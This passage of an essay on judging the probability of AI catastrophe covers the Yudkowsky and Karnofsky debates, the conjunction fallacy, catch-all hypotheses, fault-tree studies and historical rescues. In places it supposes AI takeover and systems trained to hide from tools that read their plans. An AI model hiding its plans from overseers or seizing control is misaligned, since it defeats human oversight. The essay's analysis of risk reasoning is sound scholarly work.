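A footnote to Bensinger's post records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander, who could not see how anyone becomes so sure of disaster. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can "milk uncertainty" for good outcomes. The less people trust their arguments about the future, he said, the more they should expect the matter of the Solar System to end up in a random arrangement, and almost no random arrangement has humans in it. He wisely presented this as an aid to intuition and not as a complete argument, because what ignorance implies depends on which possibilities a person spreads it over. A person who spread it over arrangements of atoms would have predicted extinction in any past century. Someone who is ignorant about how governments, researchers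 and companies will respond starts from a world that contains people, and has to be persuaded that something will remove them.

Englander distinguished uncertainty within a theory from uncertainty about which theory is right. If a person's only theory of rockets implies that the rocket will explode, further doubts about how rockets work are no reason to expect a safe landing. But other people hold theories on which the rocket flies, and some say that rockets are the wrong comparison. To be nearly certain of an explosion, a person must be nearly certain that all of them are mistaken. Yudkowsky replied that recruiting more optimists with more theories cannot make a flawed aircraft fly. He said that every very hard problem attracts people who do not see the difficulty, so anyone who grows more hopeful on hearing them could never notice that a situation was desperate.

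He is right that the mere presence of optimists is not evidence of doom or safety if they turn up in doomed and safe worlds alike. But then their presence gives no reason to lower an estimate, and the same reasoning does not cover what they say. Some of their models may explain why a particular obstacle is smaller than it looks, and such an explanation can be right however many foolish optimists there are. To keep a rival model's weight near zero, a pessimist has to find the fault in that model.

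## What added detail does to a probability

A hopeful person who is asked for a mechanism could write a more detailed story, with named techniques, dates and treaties. The added detail would give critics more to examine, but it would also make the story less likely to come true.

### Why a longer story is a less probable one

The conjunction rule is that two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone:

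P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because whenever both happen, A happens. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. It holds whether or not A and B are related.

Suppose someone sees a 40 percent chance that governments will cap the size of training runs, a 50 percent chance that researchers will then build a tool that reads an AI system's plans, and a 30 percent chance that such a tool would still work on a superhuman system. The whole story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 percent. The claim "people somehow keep control of superhuman AI" covers this story and every other one that ends the same way, so its probability is at least 6 percent and may be much higher.

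Someone who demands more detail therefore cannot be asking for a more probable story. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that extra details can make a prediction sound more plausible while making it less probable, and he invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds.

The demand to explain how things go right makes better sense as a request for new information. A person might put the chance of a good outcome at 10 percent, learn of a technique with good reasons behind it, and move to 25 percent. "Things go well thanks to this technique" is still no more probable than "things go well", but both probabilities have risen because the person has learned something. Invented details give no reason to raise either probability, because someone who writes an imaginary treaty into a hopeful story has learned nothing about treaties.

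### Ten routes to one outcome

A hopeful view can rest on several routes at once, and then the chance of a good outcome has two parts:

P(good outcome) = P(at least one listed route works) + P(every listed route fails but something unlisted works).

The second part is the hopeful share of the catch-all, which can be set to zero for now. If there are ten listed routes, each with an independent 3 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 26 percent.

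Soares, however, thinks that most alignment plans miss the same hard step. If so, the plans' chances of success are not independent. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a shared obstacle defeats every route, and that without it each of the ten routes has an independent 30 percent chance. Each route still has a 3 percent chance overall (0.1 × 0.3), but the chance that at least one works is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 10 percent.

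| Listed routes, each with a 3% chance | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Ten independent routes | 26% |
| Twenty independent routes | 46% |
| Ten routes with a shared obstacle | 9.7% |
| Twenty routes with the same shared obstacle | just under 10% |
| Ten routes with a shared obstacle, plus one independent route | 12.4% |

Whether the routes share an obstacle matters more than how many there are. Doubling the list from ten routes to twenty adds 20 percentage points if the routes are independent, but only about a quarter of a point if they all face the same obstacle. One extra route that avoids the obstacle adds 2.7 points, about ten times as much as ten extra routes that don't.

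*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a study of how people judge risk, describes the nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry, Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling its core. The designers had not separated the electrical cables that controlled the safety systems, and one fire damaged all five. Multiplying the five systems' individual failure probabilities would have made the chance of all five failing look far smaller than it was, because that calculation assumes the systems fail independently.

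The shared obstacle also limits the catch-all. If unlisted routes can succeed only in that tenth world too, they can add at most 0.3 percentage points to the 9.7 percent, however many there are. So a moderate gains almost nothing by telling Soares that there must be hundreds of undiscovered techniques, unless some of them avoid the step he considers hardest. A ban on superhuman systems would avoid that step, but it depends on governments and so has its own obstacles.

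One good reason to want hopeful people to name their routes to a good outcome is that nobody can check unnamed routes for a common weakness. Without that check, "there are many ways this could go right" is compatible with a probability of 26 percent, 10 percent or many other values. But the check doesn't require a full account of each route. It is enough to know that one depends on reading a system's internal activity and another on inspecting data centres, because those routes would probably fail for different reasons.

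### What a sharp prediction can win

Detail also makes a view easier to test against evidence. In the test with planted deceptions, the share that the detection tools catch could rise, stay level, fall a little or fall a lot from one generation of AI to the next. Someone with only a vague hope would give each result a probability of 25 percent. Someone with a more specific hope, based on a search process that is supposed to keep the tools ahead of the systems, would give a rise 70 percent and each of the other results 10 percent.

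The result supports whichever view gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. If the share rises, the evidence favors the sharp view by 0.70 to 0.25, or 2.8 to 1. If it does anything else, the evidence favors the vague view by 0.25 to 0.10, or 2.5 to 1. Someone who began at even odds would end up with 74 percent on the sharp view in the first case and 29 percent in the second.

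A sharp view doesn't deserve more credence just for being sharp. Before anyone runs the test, its 70 percent is only a prediction, and if the four results really are equally likely, that prediction will be wrong three times out of four. A vague view loses credence only when a sharper rival turns out to be right. If the two views start at even odds and the tests are independent, the vague one drops below 1 percent only after its rival has been right five times in a row. The example therefore gives pessimists a reason to prefer sharp views that have passed tests, but it doesn't justify starting a vague view near zero.

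Evidence that both worldviews expected does not change the odds between them. Well-behaved chatbots are one example, and another year without a catastrophe is too, if both worldviews expected a quiet year. A person who puts 80 percent on the dark worldview before such a year will still put 80 percent on it afterwards.

Even when an event has no precedent, its probability can reflect more than the worldview a person started from. If astronomers on a planet that nothing had ever struck saw a moon-sized rock heading towards them, they could be very confident about what was coming. They would agree about gravity, so each new measurement of the rock's path would bring their estimates closer together. People who disagree about AI often disagree about the causes at work, so they can draw opposite lessons from the same event. When a new model finds many unknown security flaws, a pessimist may see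 a system that is harder to contain, while a moderate may see better tools for defenders, so their estimates can move further apart even though both have learned from the evidence.

Even so, the conclusion is too strong. It requires the two worldviews to agree on everything short of the catastrophe, or to disagree about what the evidence means. But views that differ about how training shapes a system's aims should differ somewhere before then. The argument does show that opponents should name a result in advance and agree which way it would count. The test with planted deceptions would qualify only if pessimists accepted that a rising share was good news. Some would say that the tools will keep up until systems become superhuman and then fail, so a rise now would not be evidence either way.

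### Putting a number on what nobody has listed

The comparison of 2.8 to 1 holds whatever other views exist, but the 74 percent depends on the two views being the only ones. The statistician G.A. Barnard made this point to Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of treating probabilities as personal degrees of belief, in a discussion published in 1962 and reposted in 2015 as *The "catch-all" factor*. The probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set is complete, and Barnard thought that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data.

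The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony took up the problem in a 1970 essay, *Scientific Inference*. He included a catch-all among the hypotheses and held that a reasonable person should give every seriously proposed hypothesis enough initial credence that evidence could make it the favourite. Under that rule, nobody may start with so little credence in a benign worldview that no realistic evidence could make it the favourite. The rule is an appealing safeguard against closed minds, but it is hard to prove that reason requires it. In *Vindication*, a reply to Paul Teller, Shimony conceded that Teller's objections to his arguments were forceful.

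The probability of a catch-all hypothesis has to shrink when someone thinks of a new possibility that it covered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of doctors who have a list of known diseases plus "something else", and who move a newly discovered disease from "something else" to the list. John Earman, in his 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?*, saw a problem with repeating this, since later hypotheses get less and less probability even though being proposed later doesn't make a hypothesis less credible. If the catch-all starts at 10 percent and each new hypothesis takes half of what is left, the first gets 5 percent, the second 2.5 percent, and the fifth only about 0.3 percent.

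No one can say exactly what a catch-all hypothesis predicts. The failure of ten named alignment techniques may count against an eleventh that nobody has thought of, depending on whether it has the same fault. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, is little help here. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that updating on evidence is not enough to acquire a new hypothesis, although a larger theory of reasoning could add a way to do so.

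The philosopher Kyle Stanford's historical argument supports giving the catch-all a large probability. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a fundamental theory because it beat every rival they knew of, without thinking of another that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted. Newton's followers, for example, accepted his theory of gravity before anyone had thought of general relativity. If Stanford is right, the pessimists' theory of how training produces unwanted aims probably has rivals that nobody has thought of, and so does any moderate's theory of why things will be fine. Some of those rivals could be gloomier than anything on the list.

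Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, study how a rational person should reason in this position. One of their examples is the release of a moth in Australia in the 1920s to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. In their simplified version, a conservationist asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus and overlooks the possibility that it will also eat native plants and become a pest itself. The moth did eradicate the cactus, but other imported predators did serious harm. People learn which decisions tend to bring surprises, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that this lets a person anticipate becoming aware of something new without knowing what it will be.

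Philosophers disagree about how to represent that expectation. One objection to the catch-all is that it stands for all the remaining ways the world might be, which nobody can have clearly in mind. A more modest version covers only what a person suspects they have left out. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls against the charge that they are defective and holds that becoming aware of a new possibility means drawing finer distinctions than before. The modest version is enough for the dispute about AI. Both a moderate who says "I have probably missed some ways out" and a pessimist who says "you have probably missed some traps" are making intelligible claims.

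Noticing a new possibility can also change the probabilities of those already on the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, on which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when a new one is added. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this is wrong as a general rule, and Joe Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, points to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani. For an example in AI, suppose someone thinks a tool for reading a system's plans is twice as likely to succeed as a treaty. Then it occurs to them for the first time that training might teach systems to hide from the tool. This makes the tool less likely to succeed but doesn't affect the treaty, so the ratio of two to one should change. Thinking of a new obstacle or fix can therefore require a person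 to reassess every probability on the list.

The best basis for estimating the probability of something unforeseen is a count of past surprises. A biologist who has caught 200 butterflies cannot name the species they have not seen, but can estimate the chance that the next butterfly will belong to one of them. A standard method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is to divide the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of butterflies caught. Ten such species among 200 butterflies would give an estimate of 5 percent. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) develops a formal account of beliefs like this.

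A failure rate can serve the same purpose in engineering. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, and that engineers usually did not calculate a new dam's probability of failure. The figure covers every cause of collapse, including causes nobody has listed. It is also more trustworthy than the engineers' confidence. The builders of the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain they had solved its many problems, but it collapsed in 1976. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

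Surprises are much harder to count for superhuman AI because the two sides disagree about what to count. Some would use past technologies, and others would use first attempts at secure software. A count also doesn't show how many surprises will be good. The unlisted possibilities at a new dam are nearly all bad, but an untested compound in a drug search may be the cure. Suppose a moderate reserves 20 percent for unlisted possibilities. If one surprise in four leads to a good outcome, they add 5 percentage points to the probability of a good outcome. If three in four do, they add 15. Both sides can agree on the 20 percent and still disagree about how to divide it between good and bad outcomes. The argument over default-failure tasks bears on that division.

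### How people judge stories

People do not reliably follow the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rank eight statements about a fictional woman called Linda by probability. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description fits a feminist, and people judged how probable each statement was by how well it matched the description.

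The experiments on forecasts bear more directly on stories about AI. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events that might happen the following year. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 percent. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their average was higher, at 3.1 percent, even though any such flood would also count as a flood in North America.

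Professionals did no better. That July, 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. (These averages, like the students', are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

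Critics have suggested that people who make this mistake may understand the words differently, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That could explain some of the answers about Linda, but it doesn't explain the forecasts, because each person saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. Tversky and Kahneman think that people drift towards judging how likely a break in relations would be *if* Russia invaded, because the invasion supplies a plausible cause. Another of their experiments supports the idea that the causal link causes the mistake. They asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58 percent of people chose the second answer. When the heart attack and the age belonged to different men, only 29 percent made the mistake.

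This bias favours the more detailed story. A pessimist with a step-by-step account of extinction will tend to overestimate its probability, and so will that pessimist's readers. A moderate with an end-to-end plan risks the same error. Some outcomes can come about in many separate ways, each of them unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios makes these seem less probable than an equally probable outcome at the end of one chain of likely steps. Rescue by some unforeseen fix is one such outcome, so the bias tends to make pessimists too gloomy. Tversky and Kahneman's own example is the failure of a careful plan, which can also happen in many unlikely ways, so the bias can make planners too hopeful as well.

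### How people judge lists

The classic experiment on incomplete lists is *Fault Trees*, by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, first published in 1978. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches. The psychologists showed people a tree of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to imagine 100 such failures and divide them among the branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a tree with three of the named branches removed.

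If the people who saw a shortened tree had noticed what was missing, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems". Judging by the answers of the 93 students who saw the full tree, one group should have given that branch 46.8 percent but gave it 14. A second group, whose tree lacked different branches, should have given it 61.1 percent but gave it 22.7. Mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience did only a little better, giving it 21.5 percent when their colleagues' answers implied 44.1. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures of any kind were less common.

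Forgetfulness may not be the whole explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two others: that people are unsure which causes belong under which branch, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The "correct" figures come from people who saw a longer list, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that answers depend on the list but not that the longer list gave the right ones.

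In the dispute about AI, the direction of the error depends on what is listed. A pessimist who lists the known ways to align a superhuman system, and finds few, will tend to give too little credence to the ways nobody has listed. This tendency is the best psychological evidence for the moderates' complaint that people treat a path nobody has described as one that doesn't exist. But a moderate who lists the known ways AI could go wrong, and has an answer to each, will tend to underrate the unlisted dangers and so be too hopeful.

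Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation for such results, which is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. On this theory, breaking a description into specific possibilities raises its judged probability, and breaking down the alternative lowers it. In one experiment, people put the chance that an American would die of natural causes at 58 percent. Others judged cancer, heart attack and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent.

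Doctors also give a set of possibilities a higher total probability when more of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. One group assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, one other diagnosis and "none of the above", which they gave 50 percent. A second group's list had three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The first group gave gastroenteritis a probability of 31 percent, and the second group gave it 16 percent.

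In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages should have added up to 100 percent, since exactly one outcome had to happen, but they added up to 164 percent. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and another group for the chance that he would die there, the answers added up to 99 percent. The inflation arose when people compared one specific outcome with several others bundled together, not merely from being asked about an outcome.

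A fair question about AI should therefore describe both sides in equal detail. Comparing six kinds of catastrophe with "things go fine" will raise the estimate of catastrophe, which favours pessimists, while comparing ten promising fixes with "none of this works" will lower it, which favours moderates. The physicians' study recommends comparing possibilities at similar levels of specificity.

Adding detail to the scenarios on every side doesn't by itself solve the problem, because it can make all of them seem more likely. In his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which political experts considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, which at the time might have lost Quebec. As the experts worked through increasingly specific ways each future could come about, they judged more of the futures likely, until their probabilities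 added up to well over 100 percent. The exercise most harmed the judgment of flexible, self-critical thinkers, whom Tetlock calls foxes and who otherwise forecast better than people committed to one big idea. Foxes could imagine almost any future, and imagining it made them believe in it a little more. A moderate who is proud of seeing many ways out can make the same error, as can a pessimist who keeps finding new ways for things to go wrong.

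The number of steps in a calculation can also bias the result, even when the arithmetic is correct. Someone unwilling to give any step more than a 90 percent chance will conclude that a ten-step success has at most a 35 percent chance, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. Similarly, if they are unwilling to give any independent route to success less than 5 percent, they will conclude that twenty routes offer at least a 64 percent chance. The same bias can affect estimates such as Matthew Adelstein's, which multiplies the chances of failure at five stages to reach a probability of catastrophe. Splitting one stage into two, or merging two into one, should leave the answer unchanged, and anyone making such an estimate can check this by trying both.

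## Good outcomes that came from fixes nobody foresaw

When asked to name a technique that would make AI go well, moderates point to history. People have often worried about a danger, seen no way out, and come through anyway, usually because of several partial fixes that nobody had listed beforehand.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky made the point most clearly in a comment on one of his own posts about alignment. He had written there that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90. A reader objected that takeover is almost certain unless some very specific conditions hold, and that hardly anyone was working to bring most of them about. The reader could understand an overall estimate below 90 percent from someone who had allowed for errors in their model and for other people's opinions, but saw no reason to dismiss someone whose own model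 gave a higher figure.

Karnofsky answered that the collapse of civilisation would be unprecedented and the future is very hard to predict, so anyone who puts the chance of collapse above 90 percent needs a great deal of argument. He wrote that being unable to name a specific, likely path to success is not enough, because people have worried about many earlier risks without seeing a clear path, and those risks did not end in catastrophe. He did not say which risks he meant.

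Another commenter disputed the appeal to precedent. If the world economy kept growing at 2 percent a year, it would be about 380 times its present size in 300 years and nearly 3,000 times in 400, which would soon require a civilisation spread across the solar system. Stagnation and sudden collapse would also be unprecedented. The commenter argued that since every possible future is unprecedented, a lack of precedent cannot make any one of them improbable.

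Karnofsky then restated his point that it is hard to justify more than 90 percent confidence in anything without a strong base rate (how often an outcome occurs in similar cases), and that here there is none. This seems to conflict with his appeal to earlier risks, which is itself a rough base rate. The two claims are consistent if he uses the earlier risks only to show that a danger with no visible way out need not end in disaster. They are too few and too unlike AI to support a probability estimate.

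Used that way, these examples refute a pessimist who infers catastrophe only from the fact that nobody can say how things will go right. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a theory of how training produces unwanted aims, and one commenter defended confidence based on such a theory. The commenter wrote that a person's own model of how something works can rule out other people's models, and so justify confidence of 99 percent or more. If that person has failed to convey the model to Karnofsky, he has a reason not to adopt their estimate, but the failure is little evidence about whether they are justified in holding it.

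The commenter's answer is logically correct, but it shows only that near-certainty could be justified, not that anyone's near-certainty is. A mechanic who has just seen a cut brake line should not average their opinion with that of passengers who point out that the car has always stopped before. But the mechanic can show the passengers the brake line. Nobody can yet inspect a superhuman system, and the pessimists' theory about one could be wrong in ways they cannot see.

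### Why success can look like a mess

Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023), titled in reply to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity", makes a general case that AI could go well through luck. He assumes that the field working on misaligned AI hardly grows and produces no very surprising insights, yet he still puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent. He thinks "luck could be enough" should be the starting assumption, with the burden of proof on those who deny it, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and his gloomy assumptions leave many other outcomes possible.

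Yudkowsky would put the burden on those who predict a future with humans in it, since he regards that future as the specific event. This part of the argument will therefore persuade few people who already think alignment fails by default.

Karnofsky also argues from experience that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up. His examples are organisations he helped to build, the eradication of smallpox, the recent progress of solar power, and whatever has prevented anyone from using a nuclear weapon since 1945. He expects society to handle AI just as badly, with safety measures that fail, standards that companies can game, and reckless people inside even the best laboratories. But these flawed efforts may still help, just as a mosquito net with gaping holes may still keep the person under it from getting malaria.

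Failed ventures look chaotic too, so chaos is weak evidence either way. But if Karnofsky is right that successful ventures look chaotic from the inside, many worlds in which humanity survives would have no real plan. That weakens the argument in *AGI Ruin* that the lack of a written plan is a sign of doom. Karnofsky does suggest specific countermeasures, such as using AI systems to check one another, but the point about chaotic success doesn't depend on them.

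### Theories of muddling through

Several older theories explain why solutions might arrive that nobody described in advance. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom contrasts two ways an official could deal with inflation. The official could rank every value at stake, list every possible policy, from strict central control to the abolition of all controls, and calculate which one achieves the most. In practice, the official picks a simple goal such as steady prices, compares the few options that come to mind, and relies on the results of past small steps. The official expects to succeed only partly and to repeat the process endlessly.

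An administrator of this kind could never have written an end-to-end plan and does not need one. However, the method is limited because a record of small steps helps predict the results of similar small steps but is a poor guide to a large step of a new kind.

The mathematician John von Neumann had applied much the same idea to dangerous technology four years earlier. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which argued that safety could come only from a long series of small, correct decisions. "To ask in advance for a complete recipe would be unreasonable", von Neumann concluded. He thought people could specify only the human qualities needed: patience, flexibility and intelligence. Moderates can usefully cite him because he took the danger seriously, but he based his hope on humanity having passed similar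 tests before, which is track-record evidence.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that it can be good not to know what lies ahead. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he claimed that planners typically underestimate a project's difficulties and, to a similar extent, their own ability to solve them. They therefore start projects they would otherwise have avoided, then find ways to solve the problems that arise. He called this the principle of the Hiding Hand. His example, which Flyvbjerg recounts in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), was a huge paper mill at Karnaphuli in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85 percent of the bamboo it relied on flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, gathered bamboo elsewhere, used timber and looked for faster-growing species. This cost more than the original plan, but the mill survived. Hirschman thought the planners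 would probably never have built it if they had known about the bamboo.

Hirschman hedged the Hiding Hand principle, saying that people stuck with unexpected difficulties attack them "and sometimes even succeed" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle*, 2019). We would need statistics to know how often they succeed.

Engineering and medicine offer a parallel to Karnofsky's mosquito net. Cook observes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that hospitals, power stations and transport networks always contain many flaws and run in a partly broken state. They keep working because they have several layers of defence and because their operators constantly adjust, sometimes by improvising. Catastrophe happens only when several small failures combine, so someone who looked only at a system's known faults would wrongly expect it to collapse at once.

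Cook, a physician, says that catastrophe is always close in complex systems and that nobody can eliminate the possibility of it. He also warns that new technology often replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones, which are hard to see in advance because people are focused on the benefits. Operators, he says, learn to run a dangerous system safely only through close contact with failure. His treatise explains how a flawed system can stay safe for years once people have experience of it, but it does not show that a new one will be safe at the start.

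### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The most ambitious version of the moderates' argument is Karl Popper's in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that no one can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that no one can predict the course of history scientifically.

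The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, adds that forecasts of anything new ideas will affect tend to be too gloomy, according to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a summary of one of his talks. Forecasters can see the problems that present knowledge reveals, but not the solutions that future knowledge will supply. Deutsch reserves "prediction" for conclusions that follow from what people know now. He calls the other kind of forecast "prophecy", according to *The Beginning of Infinity*, Times Higher Education's review of his book of that name. One of his examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that physicists had already found the most important laws of physics. Einstein published the theory of relativity eleven years later.

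Popper's argument supports the moderates on one point. If solving alignment requires a new idea, nobody can be expected to state that idea now, and it is unfair to treat the lack of a stated solution as proof that none exists.

The claim that forecasts lean towards gloom when they ignore future discoveries is much weaker, because new knowledge creates dangers as well as remedies. Nielsen tells the story of Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. His ignorance of the new physics made him too optimistic about what a single weapon could do. A forecaster in 1900 who ignored all future discoveries would have missed both penicillin and the atomic bomb. Whether such forecasts are too gloomy depends on whether discoveries in the field help more than they harm, and that is the central dispute about superhuman AI.

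Deutsch also holds that probabilities are invalid for events that depend on future ideas. A moderate who accepts this can no longer put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, because the objection to 99 percent then applies to every number.

Deutsch's optimism is the view that people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve. But he also concedes, in a passage that New York Moves printed, that people fail because they did not know enough "in time". Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845 and led to a famine that killed about a million people. Farmers did not get an effective fungicide, a mixture of copper sulphate and lime, until the 1880s. Deutsch's view is consistent even with everyone in that famine dying before a solution was found.

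### How often the rescue arrives

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, made the first systematic test of the Hiding Hand. Hirschman had visited only eleven projects, while Flyvbjerg collected data on 2,062, covering dams, railways, roads, bridges, tunnels, power plants, buildings and bus lines in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. For each one he compared the actual construction cost with the estimate, or the actual use in the first year with the forecast. If Hirschman was right, costs should typically exceed the estimates, and benefits should exceed the forecasts by even more.

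Costs ran over by 39 percent on average, but benefits fell 10 percent short. Railways cost 40 percent more than planned and attracted 34 percent fewer passengers. Flyvbjerg had both figures for only 327 of the projects. By his count, benefits outran costs in about one project in five. He found no clear sign that planners had improved over the decades.

A few projects turned out as Hirschman described. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark cost 45 percent more than planned, but its use exceeded the forecast by 90 percent. The Channel Tunnel is more typical. More than five years after it opened, it carried 45 percent of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and traffic never reached the forecast levels.

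The historian Jeremy Adelman's 2013 biography of Hirschman, on which Flyvbjerg draws, helps explain why Hirschman's conclusion was so cheerful. Hirschman admitted in private that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. In his field notes he recorded project managers telling him repeatedly that their projects had failed, but he left this out of the book.

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, criticizes the test and accuses Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man, since a project can overrun its budget and still do what people needed it to do. Ika examined 161 projects funded by the World Bank, judging how well managers had kept to the plan separately from how well the result had turned out, and concluded that the Hiding Hand was the more common pattern. Flyvbjerg (2018) replied in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that the Hiding Hand exists but is a special case, present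 in a fifth of projects.

Dams have produced the sharpest disagreement. They had the worst overruns in Flyvbjerg's data, costing nearly twice their estimates. Yet Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (2023), found that 33 percent of 43 hydroelectric dams fitted Hirschman's pattern and 21 percent fitted its opposite. The first group gained 11.3 billion dollars and the second lost 2.3 billion.

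Part of the explanation is that these studies measure different things. Suppose a dam is expected to cost $100 million and bring in $200 million, but it costs $120 million and brings in $190 million. Costs were 20 percent higher than forecast and benefits 5 percent lower, so the dam counts against Hirschman in Flyvbjerg's test, although its owners are still $70 million better off. Flyvbjerg's figures show that unforeseen ingenuity seldom makes a project better than its promoters promised, but they don't show that four projects in five were mistakes.

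Even the least favourable result is compatible with a moderate view of AI risk. A rescue rate of one in five would be far too low to justify complacency, but it would also rule out 99 percent certainty of disaster. But nobody should apply that rate to AI, because a disappointing railway is not a catastrophe, and its builders can keep running it for fifty years while they look for passengers. The warning about method does apply to AI. Someone who sets out to collect examples of unexpected rescue will find many, but won't learn from them how common such rescues are.

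### Bread, spray cans and a vaccine

When moderates cite past rescues, it matters what people could have said about them in advance. In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the wheat-eating nations were in danger of running short of food. Their populations were growing, and he thought little new wheat land remained. The best way to raise yields was to add nitrogen fertiliser, but much of that came from Chilean nitrate deposits, which would not last. He expected demand for wheat to overtake supply by about 1931.

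Crookes said that chemists would have to take nitrogen from the air, which is mostly nitrogen, and he proposed doing it with an electric arc hot enough to make the gas burn. He calculated that, with cheap electricity from Niagara Falls, a ton of nitrate would cost about £5, compared with £7 10s for the Chilean product. On the five-degree scale, this is a named technique with a reason to think it would work.

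It did work, and Norwegian engineers opened a commercial arc plant in 1905, but the process used enormous amounts of electricity and soon lost to a different one. In 1909 Fritz Haber showed that he could make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure. Chemists at the German company BASF tested thousands of catalysts, and the company opened a full-sized plant in 1913. Crookes was also wrong about the land. By 1931 farmers in North America, Argentina and Australia had ploughed so much of it that the world had too much wheat, and prices had collapsed. This new farmland, which had nothing to do with his remedy, was largely why the shortage he expected did not appear on schedule.

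Moderates can fairly say that Crookes foresaw neither the process that succeeded nor the extra land. But it is also fair for pessimists to reply that he named a workable technique fifteen years before BASF opened its plant, and that nobody has done that for superhuman AI.

The ozone layer is a more mixed case. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Substitutes for spray cans were already available, including pumps and other propellants, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, identified some promising replacements in the 1970s but stopped work on them around 1980, when new regulation seemed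 unlikely and they looked expensive.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. The electronics industry then had no good replacement for the CFC it used to wash circuit boards. Within a few years, manufacturers were cleaning boards with water or with a solvent made from citrus peel. Others changed the soldering process so that the boards no longer needed washing, a fix that anyone looking only for a better cleaning fluid would have missed.

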